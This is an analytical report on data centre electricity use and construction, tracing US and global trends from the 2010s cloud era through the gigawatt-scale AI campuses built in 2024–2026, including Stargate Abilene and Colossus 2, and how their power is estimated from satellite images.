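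The number of physical servers rose by only 30%, because each one ran about five times as many instances. Average PUE fell by 25%. These two changes almost cancel out (1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98), and the remaining increase in electricity use reflects changes in the power used by servers, storage and networks. Electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year.

Compute instances are an imperfect measure of output because they count virtual machines regardless of how much work each one does. Having 6.5 times as many instances may therefore not mean 6.5 times as much computing. This affects the figure of 20% a year but not the finding on electricity.

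*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) credits better servers and storage drives with limiting growth in data centres' energy use worldwide, along with virtualisation and the move to efficient sites, as in the United States. Studies that scaled up an old estimate in line with data traffic or investment left out much of this improvement, and some concluded that worldwide use might have doubled since 2010.

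However, another bottom-up estimate, by Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute in Berlin, put worldwide use much higher, at 400 TWh in 2020, according to David Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?*. Mytton reviewed 258 published estimates and considered only those from Hintemann's and Masanet's groups credible for the world as a whole. The flat trend is therefore less certain for the world than for the United States.

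As in the early 2010s, closures of old server rooms offset the effect of new construction on total US electricity use. Under Berkeley Lab's assumptions for 2014, 100 servers at a hyperscale site could replace about 410 in companies' own data centres. Adding 27 kW of load at the hyperscale site would therefore cut national demand by 57 kW, and by more once cooling is included.

Hyperscale and colocation sites held 20% of US servers in 2014 and 57% in 2020. Given the total number of installed servers, those shares mean that such sites went from 2.8 million servers to 12 million, while all other sites fell from about 11 million to 9 million. Koomey had already noted in *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* that nearly all the growth in server shipments since 2010 went to hyperscale sites.

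If large sites' share of servers rose in a straight line, they gained about 0.9 million servers a year in 2015 and 2016, even if the total number of servers did not grow. At 250 watts each and a PUE of 1.4, those servers added about 300 MW of average draw a year, which requires 600 MW of interconnection capacity at 50% utilisation. National electricity use did not grow in those two years.

The 2024 report also lowers the hyperscale share of US servers in 2014 from 24% to 8%, which would cut the estimate of new hyperscale power draw between 2010 and 2014 from about 110 MW to about 40 MW a year.

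Companies could only move out of their old server rooms once, so this source of savings was bound to shrink, but it had not run out by the end of the decade. Almost 56% of the world's data centre capacity was still on companies' own premises in early 2019, according to Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. Masanet and his co-authors thought that further efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of demand. In Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), Masanet also warned of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade". In the United States, the rise had already started by the last two years his paper covered.

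### Leasing and construction in the pandemic

The property firm CBRE tracks wholesale colocation, in which tenants lease large blocks of capacity. Its main figures cover seven US markets: Northern Virginia, Dallas, Silicon Valley, Chicago, Phoenix, the New York area and Atlanta. The figures exclude the data centres that hyperscale operators build for themselves, which are often the largest. Net absorption is the capacity tenants newly take up minus the capacity they give back.

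| Date | Under construction | Total inventory | Net absorption in previous six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 373 MW | over 2,700 MW | 135 MW |
| Mid-2021 | 528 MW | about 3,090 MW | under 151 MW |
| End of 2021 | 728 MW | – | – |
| Mid-2022 | over 1,600 MW | 3,711 MW | 453 MW |

The mid-2021 inventory and absorption figures are calculated from the growth rates in CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2022* (2022). The mid-2020 construction and inventory figures come from Zander's *Data centers critical to business operations*, and the mid-2021 construction figure comes from Gerrity's *Cloud Services, Social Media Driving U.S. Data Center Demand in 2021* (2021).

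Data centre construction largely continued through the first Covid-19 lockdowns. North American governments treated data centres as essential infrastructure, and only a handful of projects paused, according to Data Center Dynamics' *North American data center boom continues despite Covid-19*. Mission Critical's *CBRE Releases Its H1 2020 Report* shows that leasing was weaker at first, with lower absorption in the first half of 2020 than in the record first halves of 2018 and 2019. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook then leased heavily as work and entertainment moved online, according to Data Center Frontier's *Data Bytes*.

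Capacity under construction grew much faster than inventory. CBRE's *Q2 2016 National Data Center Market Update* (2016) reported 189 MW under construction. That figure took four years to double, although CBRE may have covered a different set of markets in 2016. It then more than quadrupled in two years, to 1,600 MW in mid-2022. Completed space grew by about 1,000 MW between mid-2020 and mid-2022, an average of 500 MW a year, so the 1,600 MW under construction equalled more than three years of building at that pace.

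CBRE revises its figures too. BD+C's *North American data center construction rises 25% to record high* (2023) gives 1,830 MW for mid-2022, whereas CBRE had reported "more than 1,600" MW at the time. CBRE also described the original figure as "over double" that of a year earlier, although it was triple the 528 MW published in 2021. The rise is steep either way, but the exact multiple depends on which edition the earlier number comes from.

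Tenants also wanted larger blocks of capacity. Data Center Frontier's *After Record Growth in 2021, Data Centers Are Building Bigger for 2022* reports that at the end of 2021 the property firm JLL was seeing more requests for 20 MW or more than for 1 MW, and some for over 36 MW, which JLL called previously unheard of. The article also reports that CBRE predicted more leases above 100 MW. The IEA's range for a conventional data centre is 10 to 25 MW, so a tenant leasing 20 MW or more could fill at least one whole building. These figures are lease sizes, and one lease might cover several buildings or capacity that the landlord finishes in stages.

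By the end of 2022, Northern Virginia, the largest market, was short of power. Only 0.98% of its wholesale space was vacant, and tenants had absorbed a record 437 MW over the year, according to CBRE's *Primary Market* (2023). Data centre operators expected the local utility, Dominion Energy, to provide significantly less power for new projects until about 2026.

### Where things stood in late 2022

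Synergy Research Group counted 728 hyperscale sites at the end of 2021. Its *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark* (2024) gives a total of 992 at the end of 2023. The number in late 2022 was between these totals, and their midpoint is 860.

| Measure | Level | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale sites, worldwide | about 860 | 50 to 60 openings a year in 2019 and 2020 |
| Hyperscale capacity, worldwide | megawatts not published | doubling in under four years |
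| US electricity use | 130 to 150 TWh a year | about 18% a year since 2018 |
| Wholesale colocation, seven US markets, mid-2022 | 3.7 GW | 20% in a year |
| Under construction in those markets, mid-2022 | 1.6 to 1.8 GW | two to three times the mid-2021 level |

Each measure in these rows was growing before ChatGPT's release, and construction had accelerated sharply in the year before it. CBRE and JLL attributed the demand to cloud companies and social media. Since a data centre takes two to three years to open, most of the capacity that opened in 2023, and some of what opened in 2024, came from decisions companies made before ChatGPT's release.

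## The first two years after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2024

Companies could buy AI servers in 2023 much faster than they could put up buildings for them, so most of the servers delivered in 2023 and 2024 must have gone into buildings planned before ChatGPT came out. Those buildings suited them badly, because an AI server uses far more power than an ordinary one in the same space. Engineers had to design the next buildings for much more power per rack.

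### From chip to rack

Berkeley Lab estimates that a typical two-processor server sold in 2023 drew at most 600 watts. NVIDIA rates a single H100, the GPU in greatest demand that year, at up to 700 watts. A standard H100 server holds eight H100s, which account for 5.6 kW of its rated 10.2 kW. The rest allows for ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans.

A server's rated power is the sum of the maximum draw of every component, and servers rarely reach it. In Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, Shehabi, Smith and their co-authors combined their own measurements of an H100 server with public benchmark results to estimate that it draws about 7.9 kW when a training job keeps it fully busy, the same as 13 conventional servers at full load. When idle, it draws about 18% of its rated power, or 1.8 kW, which is three times what a conventional server draws at full load.

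The H100 server is 36 cm high, according to NVIDIA. One server would use the entire power budget of an ordinary 10 kW rack and leave about four-fifths of the rack empty. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*, part of a design guide for large clusters, describes four servers per rack as typical, which comes to about 41 kW.

Blackwell, the next generation of chips, went further. Its main product is a complete rack of 72 GPUs that work as a single system. TechRadar puts it at 120 kW and 1.36 tonnes, and TechSpot gives 120 to 140 kW. Operators were not yet installing these racks when Berkeley Lab's report came out in December 2024, but anyone designing a building that year had to allow for them.

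### What a dense rack does to a building

The table shows what a hall needs for each kind of rack. The last column assumes that the air warms by 12°C as it passes through the rack.

| Rack | Power per rack | Racks that use 1 MW | Power of 100 racks | Air needed per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 100 | 1 MW | 0.7 m³ a second |
| Four H100 servers | 41 kW | 24 | 4.1 MW | 2.8 m³ a second |
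| 72 Blackwell GPUs | 120 kW | 8 | 12 MW | 8.3 m³ a second |

A cubic metre of air carries away about 1.2 kilojoules of heat for each degree it warms, or about 14.4 kilojoules if it warms by 12 degrees. Nearly all of a rack's power turns into heat, so dividing that power by 14.4 kilojoules per cubic metre gives the airflow needed. The Blackwell rack needs 8.3 cubic metres a second. Pushing that much air through a cabinet front of about 1.2 square metres would create a wind of 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h, through tightly packed electronics, and the fans would need a lot of power.

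Water carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so 2.4 litres a second would remove the same amount of heat. The Blackwell rack therefore has connections for liquid coolant. A building that houses such racks needs pumps, heat exchangers and pipes to every row, which an air-cooled hall may not have. H100 servers could still be cooled with air, which made them much easier to fit into existing buildings.

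Dense racks need less floor space, which NVIDIA advertises as an advantage of liquid cooling. By the table's figures, 8 racks replace 100. The building shrinks by much less, because a megawatt of computers needs about the same transformers, backup generators and outdoor cooling equipment no matter how few racks hold them. The floor also has to bear more weight under each rack.

Power is usually the harder limit. A building with 1,000 racks of ordinary servers needs 10 MW of IT power, or 13 MW with cooling and losses at the typical peak ratio of 1.3. The same number of H100 racks would need about 53 MW in total, and Blackwell racks would need 156 MW. A utility can often supply 13 MW from its local network, but 156 MW normally requires a dedicated substation and a connection to high-voltage lines. An owner who installs these racks without getting more power has to leave most of the floor empty.

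Many sites also cannot deliver enough power to any single rack. TechRadar notes that many data centres support at most 60 kW a rack. One standard H100 rack would draw more power than any rack in most of the facilities the Uptime Institute surveyed in 2026.

Training also makes the load less steady. The servers in a cluster work on one problem in step and pause together to exchange results. In one test that Smith and her co-authors examined, eight H100 servers training a language model all drew less power at the same moments. Changes in power draw from thousands of unrelated cloud jobs tend to even out, but these dips reach the substation together. According to the report, they can be especially difficult for grid operators to handle.

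### What opened

The number of hyperscale sites worldwide grew steadily through both years. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Capacity to Almost Triple in Next Six Years* (2023) counted 926 in mid-2023. Synergy's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) put the total at 992 at the end of 2023 and 1,136 at the end of 2024. Synergy reported 137 openings in 2024, close to the rise of 144 in the total, so the late additions that distorted its earlier counts had little effect that year.

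AI made little difference to how fast the number of operating sites grew. The total rose by 131 in 2021, by 264 over 2022 and 2023, and by 144 in 2024. In April 2024 Synergy Research Group expected 120 to 130 openings a year, and in March 2025 it raised its forecast only to 130 to 140. The pipeline grew from 427 sites to 504 between October 2023 and March 2025 but stayed at about 45% of the operating total, close to its 43% share in early 2022.

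Synergy expected AI to make new sites larger instead. Its 2023 release forecast that the average site opening over the next six years would soon have more than double the capacity of the average existing one. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Capacity to Triple by 2030, Driven by Generative AI* (2025) forecast "almost double" for sites opening over the next four years. Both forecasts were based partly on the pipeline, and they fit Synergy's other numbers. If 135 sites opened each year at twice the existing average capacity, the 540 new sites would nearly double total capacity in four years. The same number at the existing average would add only 48%.

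Data centre construction had accelerated less by the end of 2024 than the forecasts might suggest. Synergy Research Group said in March 2025 that the number of sites had doubled in five years and capacity in less than four, the same doubling times it had given in autumn 2021. Both periods began well before ChatGPT's release, so they would hide a recent change. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, described the growth in new sites' size as "supercharged in the last few quarters". Synergy later reported that the capacity added each quarter had risen 170% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. Steady growth of 19% a year would have produced a rise of about 69%, so additions did accelerate, though some of the acceleration came in 2025.

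The average also does not show how much sites varied in size. Dinsdale says operators were opening more small sites near their customers while their main sites were getting bigger. CIO Dive reports that Oracle, which favoured smaller sites, went from 68 to 101 cloud regions in 2024.

Construction rose before openings did. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's data center rush hits new peak*, which uses CBRE's data, reports that construction in the Atlanta area essentially doubled each year from 2022 to 2024, when it reached 3,450 MW. The area rose from the sixth-largest US data centre market to the second-largest. Northern Virginia was already short of power, and Mike Lash of CBRE attributed much of the surge in leasing to utilities' spare capacity, which tenants used up in one cycle.

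The 3,450 MW is probably too high for the amount under construction at any one time. The newspaper also reports that the 2025 figure was 15% higher, at 3,968 MW, but that construction in the second half of 2025 was 4% lower than a year earlier. Both can be true if each annual figure is the sum of two half-year snapshots, which would count a project twice if it was under construction on both dates. In that case, Atlanta had at least 2,070 MW under construction at the end of 2024, still more than CBRE had found in its seven main US markets combined in mid-2022. The yearly doubling holds either way.

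### Electricity use in 2023 and 2024

Berkeley Lab has published two estimates of US data centre electricity use in 2023. The first, from December 2024, was 176 TWh. In June 2026, Smith and colleagues put use in 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity, and slightly lowered the figures for earlier years. They show the new 2023 value only in a chart, but they report 14% growth from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, though rounding could move that by a TWh or so. Comparing the old 176 TWh with the new 192 TWh would understate growth at 9%, because the two figures come from different versions of the model.

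IDC reduced its estimate of GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024, which accounts for part of the revision. Most of the rest comes from new assumptions about inference servers, which answer users' requests. In the model, a server's average power rises from its idle level to its operating level in proportion to its utilisation.

An H100 server draws 70% of its rated power, or 7.1 kW, when operating and 20%, or 2.0 kW, when idle. The 2024 report assumed that inference servers were busy 40% of the time, for an average of 4.1 kW. Industry experts then told the team that the true figure was much lower, and the new edition assumes about 16% for 2024, for an average of 2.9 kW. A training server, at 80%, averages 6.1 kW. The estimate fell by 8 TWh even though the new edition adds custom AI chips such as Google's TPU, so the other changes must have lowered it by more than that.

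Neither edition measured these utilisation rates, and the experts' view rests on experience rather than published data. The 192 TWh could therefore move again.

US data centre electricity use grew 14% in 2024, slower than the average of about 18% a year from 2018 to 2023 in the earlier edition. The increase of 24 TWh equals an average draw of about 2.7 GW, compared with 2.3 GW a year over those five years. By US electricity use alone, data centres grew at much the same pace up to the end of 2024 as before ChatGPT.

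### Why the power draw came late

Smith and colleagues estimate growth of 22% for 2025, using shipment data for the first three quarters, and project 29% for 2026. Electricity use followed the 2023 rush to order chips only after several delays.

Buyers order chips six months to two years before delivery, and a server delivered in the middle of a year runs for only half of that year. US data centres received more than 1.5 million servers with AI accelerators in 2024, over a third of the 4.2 million they had by the end of that year. If deliveries were spread evenly, the 2024 total includes only about half of the electricity the new servers use in a full year, and the rest is added in 2025.

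The 4.2 million accelerated servers also included many that drew much less power than an H100 server, because these servers last about five years in the model. Servers built around the older A100 chip are rated at 6.5 kW, against 10.2 kW for the H100, and smaller servers with two or four GPUs draw less still. The average power draw rises as operators replace these machines.

Construction starts take longer to show up than orders, since a building begun in mid-2023 would normally open in 2025 or 2026. Its owner has to secure enough power to run every server at its maximum, though servers that handle inference may average less than a third of that. The model counts servers from when manufacturers ship them. If buyers stored some while waiting for halls with enough power, the actual power draw in 2023 and 2024 was lower than the estimate.

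### Refitted halls and the share of ordinary cloud

Owners could house AI servers without waiting for a new building. They could fill a few racks in an existing hall, up to its power limit, or refit the hall with stronger electrical equipment and better cooling. NVIDIA (2023), in a design guide issued that May, gave guidelines for "selecting or configuring" a data centre for H100 servers and promised that a cluster would take weeks to install. Synergy expected "some degree of retrofitting" in both its 2023 and 2025 forecasts. xAI's first Colossus cluster, which started up in Memphis in 2024, occupied a former factory.

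A redirected hall uses more electricity if it was half-empty before, but adds no sites or capacity. A refit can add megawatts without changing Synergy's count, which rises only with a new building. Facilities Dive's report on Synergy's 2023 forecast attributed the expected growth to both new building and upgrades, but Synergy did not publish a split. Construction times suggest that redirected and refitted halls, together with cloud buildings already under way, held most of the AI servers installed by the end of 2024.

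US data centre electricity use rose by 116 TWh from 2016 to 2023, according to Berkeley Lab's first edition. The electricity used by AI servers grew from almost nothing to just over 40 TWh, or roughly 46 to 56 TWh with cooling, depending on how efficient their buildings were. AI therefore accounted for roughly 40 to 48% of the increase, and conventional servers, storage and networks for the rest.

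The next table extends the split to 2024. The AI figures in its last two columns are calculated from other numbers in the two editions, so they are much less certain than the totals.

| US electricity use, TWh | 2023, first edition | 2023, revised | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 176 | about 168 | 192 |
| AI servers, without cooling | just over 40 | about 35 | 45 to 50 |
| Conventional servers, without cooling | nearly 60 | nearly 60 | about 60 (assumed) |

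The revised 2023 figure for AI assumes that the whole 8 TWh reduction came from AI servers and their cooling. For 2024, Smith and colleagues say that cooling and other building systems used 31% of the total and networks 4.5%. Storage probably used about 17 TWh, which leaves about 107 TWh for servers. Subtracting 60 TWh for conventional machines gives 47 TWh for AI, or an average of about 1.3 kW per accelerated server in use at the end of the year. That is plausible, since they put the average for servers with custom chips at 0.95 kW, and servers with eight GPUs draw more.

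AI's share of the growth depends most on the assumption that conventional servers stayed at 60 TWh. Total server shipments to US customers fell from more than 6.5 million in 2022 to 5.9 million in 2024, even though AI machines made up a growing part of them. Data Center Frontier's *Just Wait* (October 2023) described cloud companies as being in a "digestion cycle", still absorbing what they had already bought, and said AI spending had not yet made up the difference. AI accounted for about 60 to 70% of the growth in 2024 if conventional use was flat, and closer to half if it rose by 3 TWh. Ordinary computing therefore still contributed perhaps a third to a half of the growth two years after ChatGPT's release, though some of that was network equipment for AI clusters.

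Worldwide figures suggest that conventional servers' share of growth then fell sharply. Gartner (2026), a market-research firm, estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025, up 83.6%, and conventional servers 193 TWh, up 0.9%. These estimates imply that AI servers used about 52 TWh in 2024 and conventional ones 191 TWh, so AI accounted for 43 of the 45 TWh added in 2025. The 2024 figure for AI servers is hard to reconcile with 45 to 50 TWh for the United States alone, which would leave very little for the rest of the world. The mismatch may arise partly because Smith and colleagues, lacking data on location, assume that every custom AI chip in the world went to an American site.

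Cloud companies may have kept building for conventional servers even though those servers' electricity use stayed flat, because newer servers can do more work for the same power, as they did in the 2010s. Lash said in early 2026 that demand in Atlanta came from cloud computing as well as AI. AI servers are also used for more than chatbots. Google's TPUs and Meta's own accelerators made up most of the custom chips shipped in 2024, in nearly equal numbers. Meta designed its chips mainly to rank posts and advertisements, which its data centres already did before ChatGPT.

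## Gigawatt AI campuses, 2024 to 2026

The first campuses designed for AI at close to gigawatt scale began to open in 2025. By the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 1,246 MW of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana had 1,037 MW, Stargate Abilene in Texas 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia 636 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

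These figures come from Epoch AI, whose database is the main public source on such sites. Companies rarely publish how much of a campus is running, so the database relies on satellite images, permits and company statements. Some of the figures it lists as current are projections for dates that have since passed.

### Abilene, step by step

Stargate Abilene is one of the best-documented campuses. Crusoe developed its eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Two come from Cleanview, a firm that tracks power and data centre projects. The September 2024 date is from its newsletter *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and the December 2024 date is from its profile of the site.

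| Date | Stage | Operating IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| September 2024 | Crusoe starts to put up both buildings | 0 |
| December 2024 | First building shell complete | 0 |
| June 2025 | Chillers in place at Building 1, first racks arrive | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 running | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 running | 206 MW |
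| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 running | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 running | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 running (estimate) | 824 MW |

Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to operation. Crusoe spent about three months preparing the ground and three more on the shell. Fitting the power and cooling equipment took another six. Oracle then had about three months to install 50,000 GPUs in roughly 700 racks of 72, a rate of seven or eight racks a day.

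The electricity supply also grew in stages. The site already had a 200 MW substation, which Epoch AI judged sufficient for the first two buildings, although it estimated that their combined peak demand could reach 294 MW. Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, and had finished 360 MW of on-site generation by January 2026. A 1 GW substation looked complete in July 2026.

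Some of the dates are disputed. Crusoe announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live. Cleanview therefore counts 12 months from the start of construction to operation for both, the fastest it had measured. But a satellite image taken four days before the announcement shows trucks and construction equipment still around Building 2. Epoch AI dates that building's opening to late December, almost 19 months after land clearing began.

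Epoch AI has also dated openings too early. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted four buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch AI moved the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

The 618 MW figure is much firmer, because an Oracle executive gave it to investors. He gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated that they would open at the start of November, reasoning that Building 8 looked in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025, and that Building 3 opened seven months later. Building 3's revised opening date makes that gap eight months, which would move the estimate for the last two buildings to mid-November.

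Each building at Abilene needs about 147 MW of facility power at peak, including cooling. Seven buildings need 1,029 MW, so the campus passed 1 GW when the seventh opened, about 29 months after land clearing began. The whole campus needs just under 1.2 GW. OpenAI had planned to expand it to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

### Estimating power from satellite images

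A data centre's size can be judged from its cooling equipment, because a site needs enough of it to remove the computers' heat and it usually stands outdoors, where it can be seen. Epoch AI estimates power in four steps.

1. Identify the type of cooling unit in a high-resolution image and count the units.
2. Estimate the cooling capacity of one unit from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The formula for this comes from the specifications of hundreds of products.
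3. Calculate IT power: capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.
4. Calculate facility power: IT power × peak PUE.

The image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for the towers. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by standard industry ratios.

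If the number and type of chips are known, a more reliable estimate is IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14, where the last factor covers networking and other equipment outside the AI servers. At Abilene, a Blackwell rack uses 130 kW and holds 72 GPUs, or about 1.8 kW per GPU. The 50,000 GPUs in each building therefore need 50,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.14 = 103 MW, the same as the building's listed IT power.

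Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate from chip numbers, its cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. The model was nearly exact in the two cases where the cooling capacity was known. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data after finding larger errors, so it would probably be less accurate on a new site.

More cautiously, 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW would usually have between about 710 and 1,400 MW. Product specifications allow for larger errors, since a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or double the model's estimate, depending on how hard its fans run.

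Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original estimate.

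The cooling method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. These include the buildings at New Carlisle, the largest known site for much of the past 18 months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports. There is one good check on its estimate. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI had marked as operating.

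Opening dates are harder to observe than construction, so Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. Sometimes there is better evidence. In August 2026, an infrared drone video of Prometheus showed heat from the roof vents of four of its six buildings, while turbines with 69% of the neighbouring power plant's capacity were running.

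The database is also incomplete. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its 99 sites now have a total of 20.4 GW of facility power. Much of the growth in that total came from adding sites that were already open, so it does not show how fast companies are building. The timelines of individual campuses are better evidence. So is the size of the largest campus, because Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites first.

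### Five sites due to reach 1 GW in 2026

In November 2025 Epoch AI listed five campuses that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. It also estimated that the sites it followed would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. These times depended on forecasts, since the largest site then had 398 MW of IT power.

The table compares the forecasts with the latest figures. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for New Carlisle and by 1.2 to 1.4 for the next three sites, whose true ratio of facility to IT power is unclear. Abilene's facility power is 147 MW per building.

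| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Latest IT power | Latest facility power | Passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5 to 1.7 GW | April to June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.8 to 0.9 GW | No |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8 to 0.9 GW | No |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | About November 2026 |

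Three of the five sites passed 1 GW in 2026, each two to four months later than forecast. Epoch AI expects its dates for record-sized sites to be accurate to within three months only 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's two-month delay could be a dating error. Its March date was inferred from how long earlier buildings on the campus took.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 490 MW of IT power on 6 April 2026 and 946 MW on 15 June, so it crossed the line between those dates. Teslarati reported that Elon Musk, whose company runs the site, had said in January that it was already the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI put it at only 239 MW that month. A later filing for SpaceX's share sale supports the lower figure. It describes a first cluster of about 210 MW, which gives 239 MW when multiplied by 1.14, followed by a second of 220 MW and an expansion of more than 400 MW.

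Fairwater Atlanta missed the November forecast, which had listed it as "borderline", mainly because it is smaller than Epoch AI had thought. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, all four buildings were running by mid-June, three months after the forecast date, and no further growth is expected. Two more building shells are going up on the campus, but their tenant is unknown.

Prometheus is short of electricity. Meta put many of its servers there in weatherproof tents, which are quick to erect, and planned to power them from two 200 MW gas plants next door. Cleanview reported that the plants were due in the third quarter of 2026. In August a dozen tents in the north of the campus looked finished but were waiting for a power connection. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* assumed in October that both plants would be fully running by 30 November. The latest figure, 676 MW, matches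 that assumption, so it does not confirm that the plants started on time. On the same timeline, Prometheus would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2027.

### Build times compared with the cloud era

Colossus 2 reached 1 GW 13 to 16 months after land clearing began, New Carlisle after about 25 months and Abilene after about 29. These are the fastest cases, since slower campuses have not yet reached 1 GW. Fairwater Wisconsin opened its first building 33 months after clearing began in July 2023. It could pass 1 GW in February 2027, after about 43 months, or not until 2028 if its peak PUE is close to 1.2.

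These figures depend a good deal on the starting point. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, seven months after the first land clearing, which would cut the time to 1 GW from 25 months to 18. Prometheus would take about five years from the first clearing in April 2022, but GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) says the campus began as a conventional data centre and switched to AI in early 2025. Counted from the switch, it would take two to two and a half years.

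Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI began with an existing building. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the site needed six months to reach 200 MW, compared with about 15 months for other large clusters. According to the satellite record, cooling for 200 MW was in place after six months, but the computers started about six weeks later.

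xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, was faster still. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, put its construction at 122 days and its size at about 300 MW. The 122 days probably cover only the first stage, since Epoch AI lists 139 MW of IT power in September 2024 and 278 MW the following February. That site was a former factory, so xAI had no shell to build.

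A hyperscale data centre usually takes 18 to 36 months to site, build and commission, according to Quartz (2026), which cites the trade publication *POWER Magazine*. This is a current estimate and includes the search for a site, which the satellite dates leave out. It is still a reasonable benchmark for the cloud era because it is consistent with the IEA's figure of two to three years for a data centre. By that standard, Abilene's first building was fairly quick at 16 months and Fairwater Wisconsin's was ordinary at 33.

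The campuses differ from cloud-era sites much more in how much power companies add each month than in construction time. The IEA puts a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 MW. Even a 25 MW site finished in 18 months would add only 1.4 MW a month. Abilene added an average of 28 MW of IT power a month between land clearing and November 2026, New Carlisle added 32 MW a month to October 2026, and Colossus 2 added about 61 MW a month to June 2026.

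Part of the gain comes from larger buildings. One building at Abilene has at least four times the IT power of a conventional data centre, and the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin has about 15 times as much. The rest comes from building in parallel. At Abilene, Crusoe had roofs on later buildings before the first one opened, so more buildings opened every two to five months after that, even though each took well over a year to build.

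The larger sites of the late cloud era may be a fairer comparison. Epoch AI lists a Microsoft site called Project Osmium that grew from 48 MW of IT power at the start of 2021 to 95 MW in mid-2023, or 1.6 MW a month. Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, grew from 79 MW in January 2023 to 237 MW by August 2024, or about 8 MW a month. Both grew much more slowly than the three gigawatt campuses, but the database was not designed to find the largest sites of those years, so there may have been bigger ones.

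### How fast the record has grown

The largest site by power is not always the largest by computing capacity. The table shows the largest site by each measure at seven dates, with computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

| Date | Most IT power | Most computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Google Papillion, 237 MW | Colossus 1, 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, 278 MW | Colossus 1, 200,000 |
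| June 2025 | New Carlisle, 398 MW | New Carlisle, 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, 626 MW | New Carlisle, 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, 910 MW | New Carlisle, 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, 946 MW | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, 1,246 MW | Colossus 2, 1,475,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity had doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. In September it found that the record for IT power had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year.

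Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. If power grows 2.3-fold in a year and each megawatt supports 1.4 times as much computing, computing capacity grows about 3.2-fold, close to the measured 3.3-fold.

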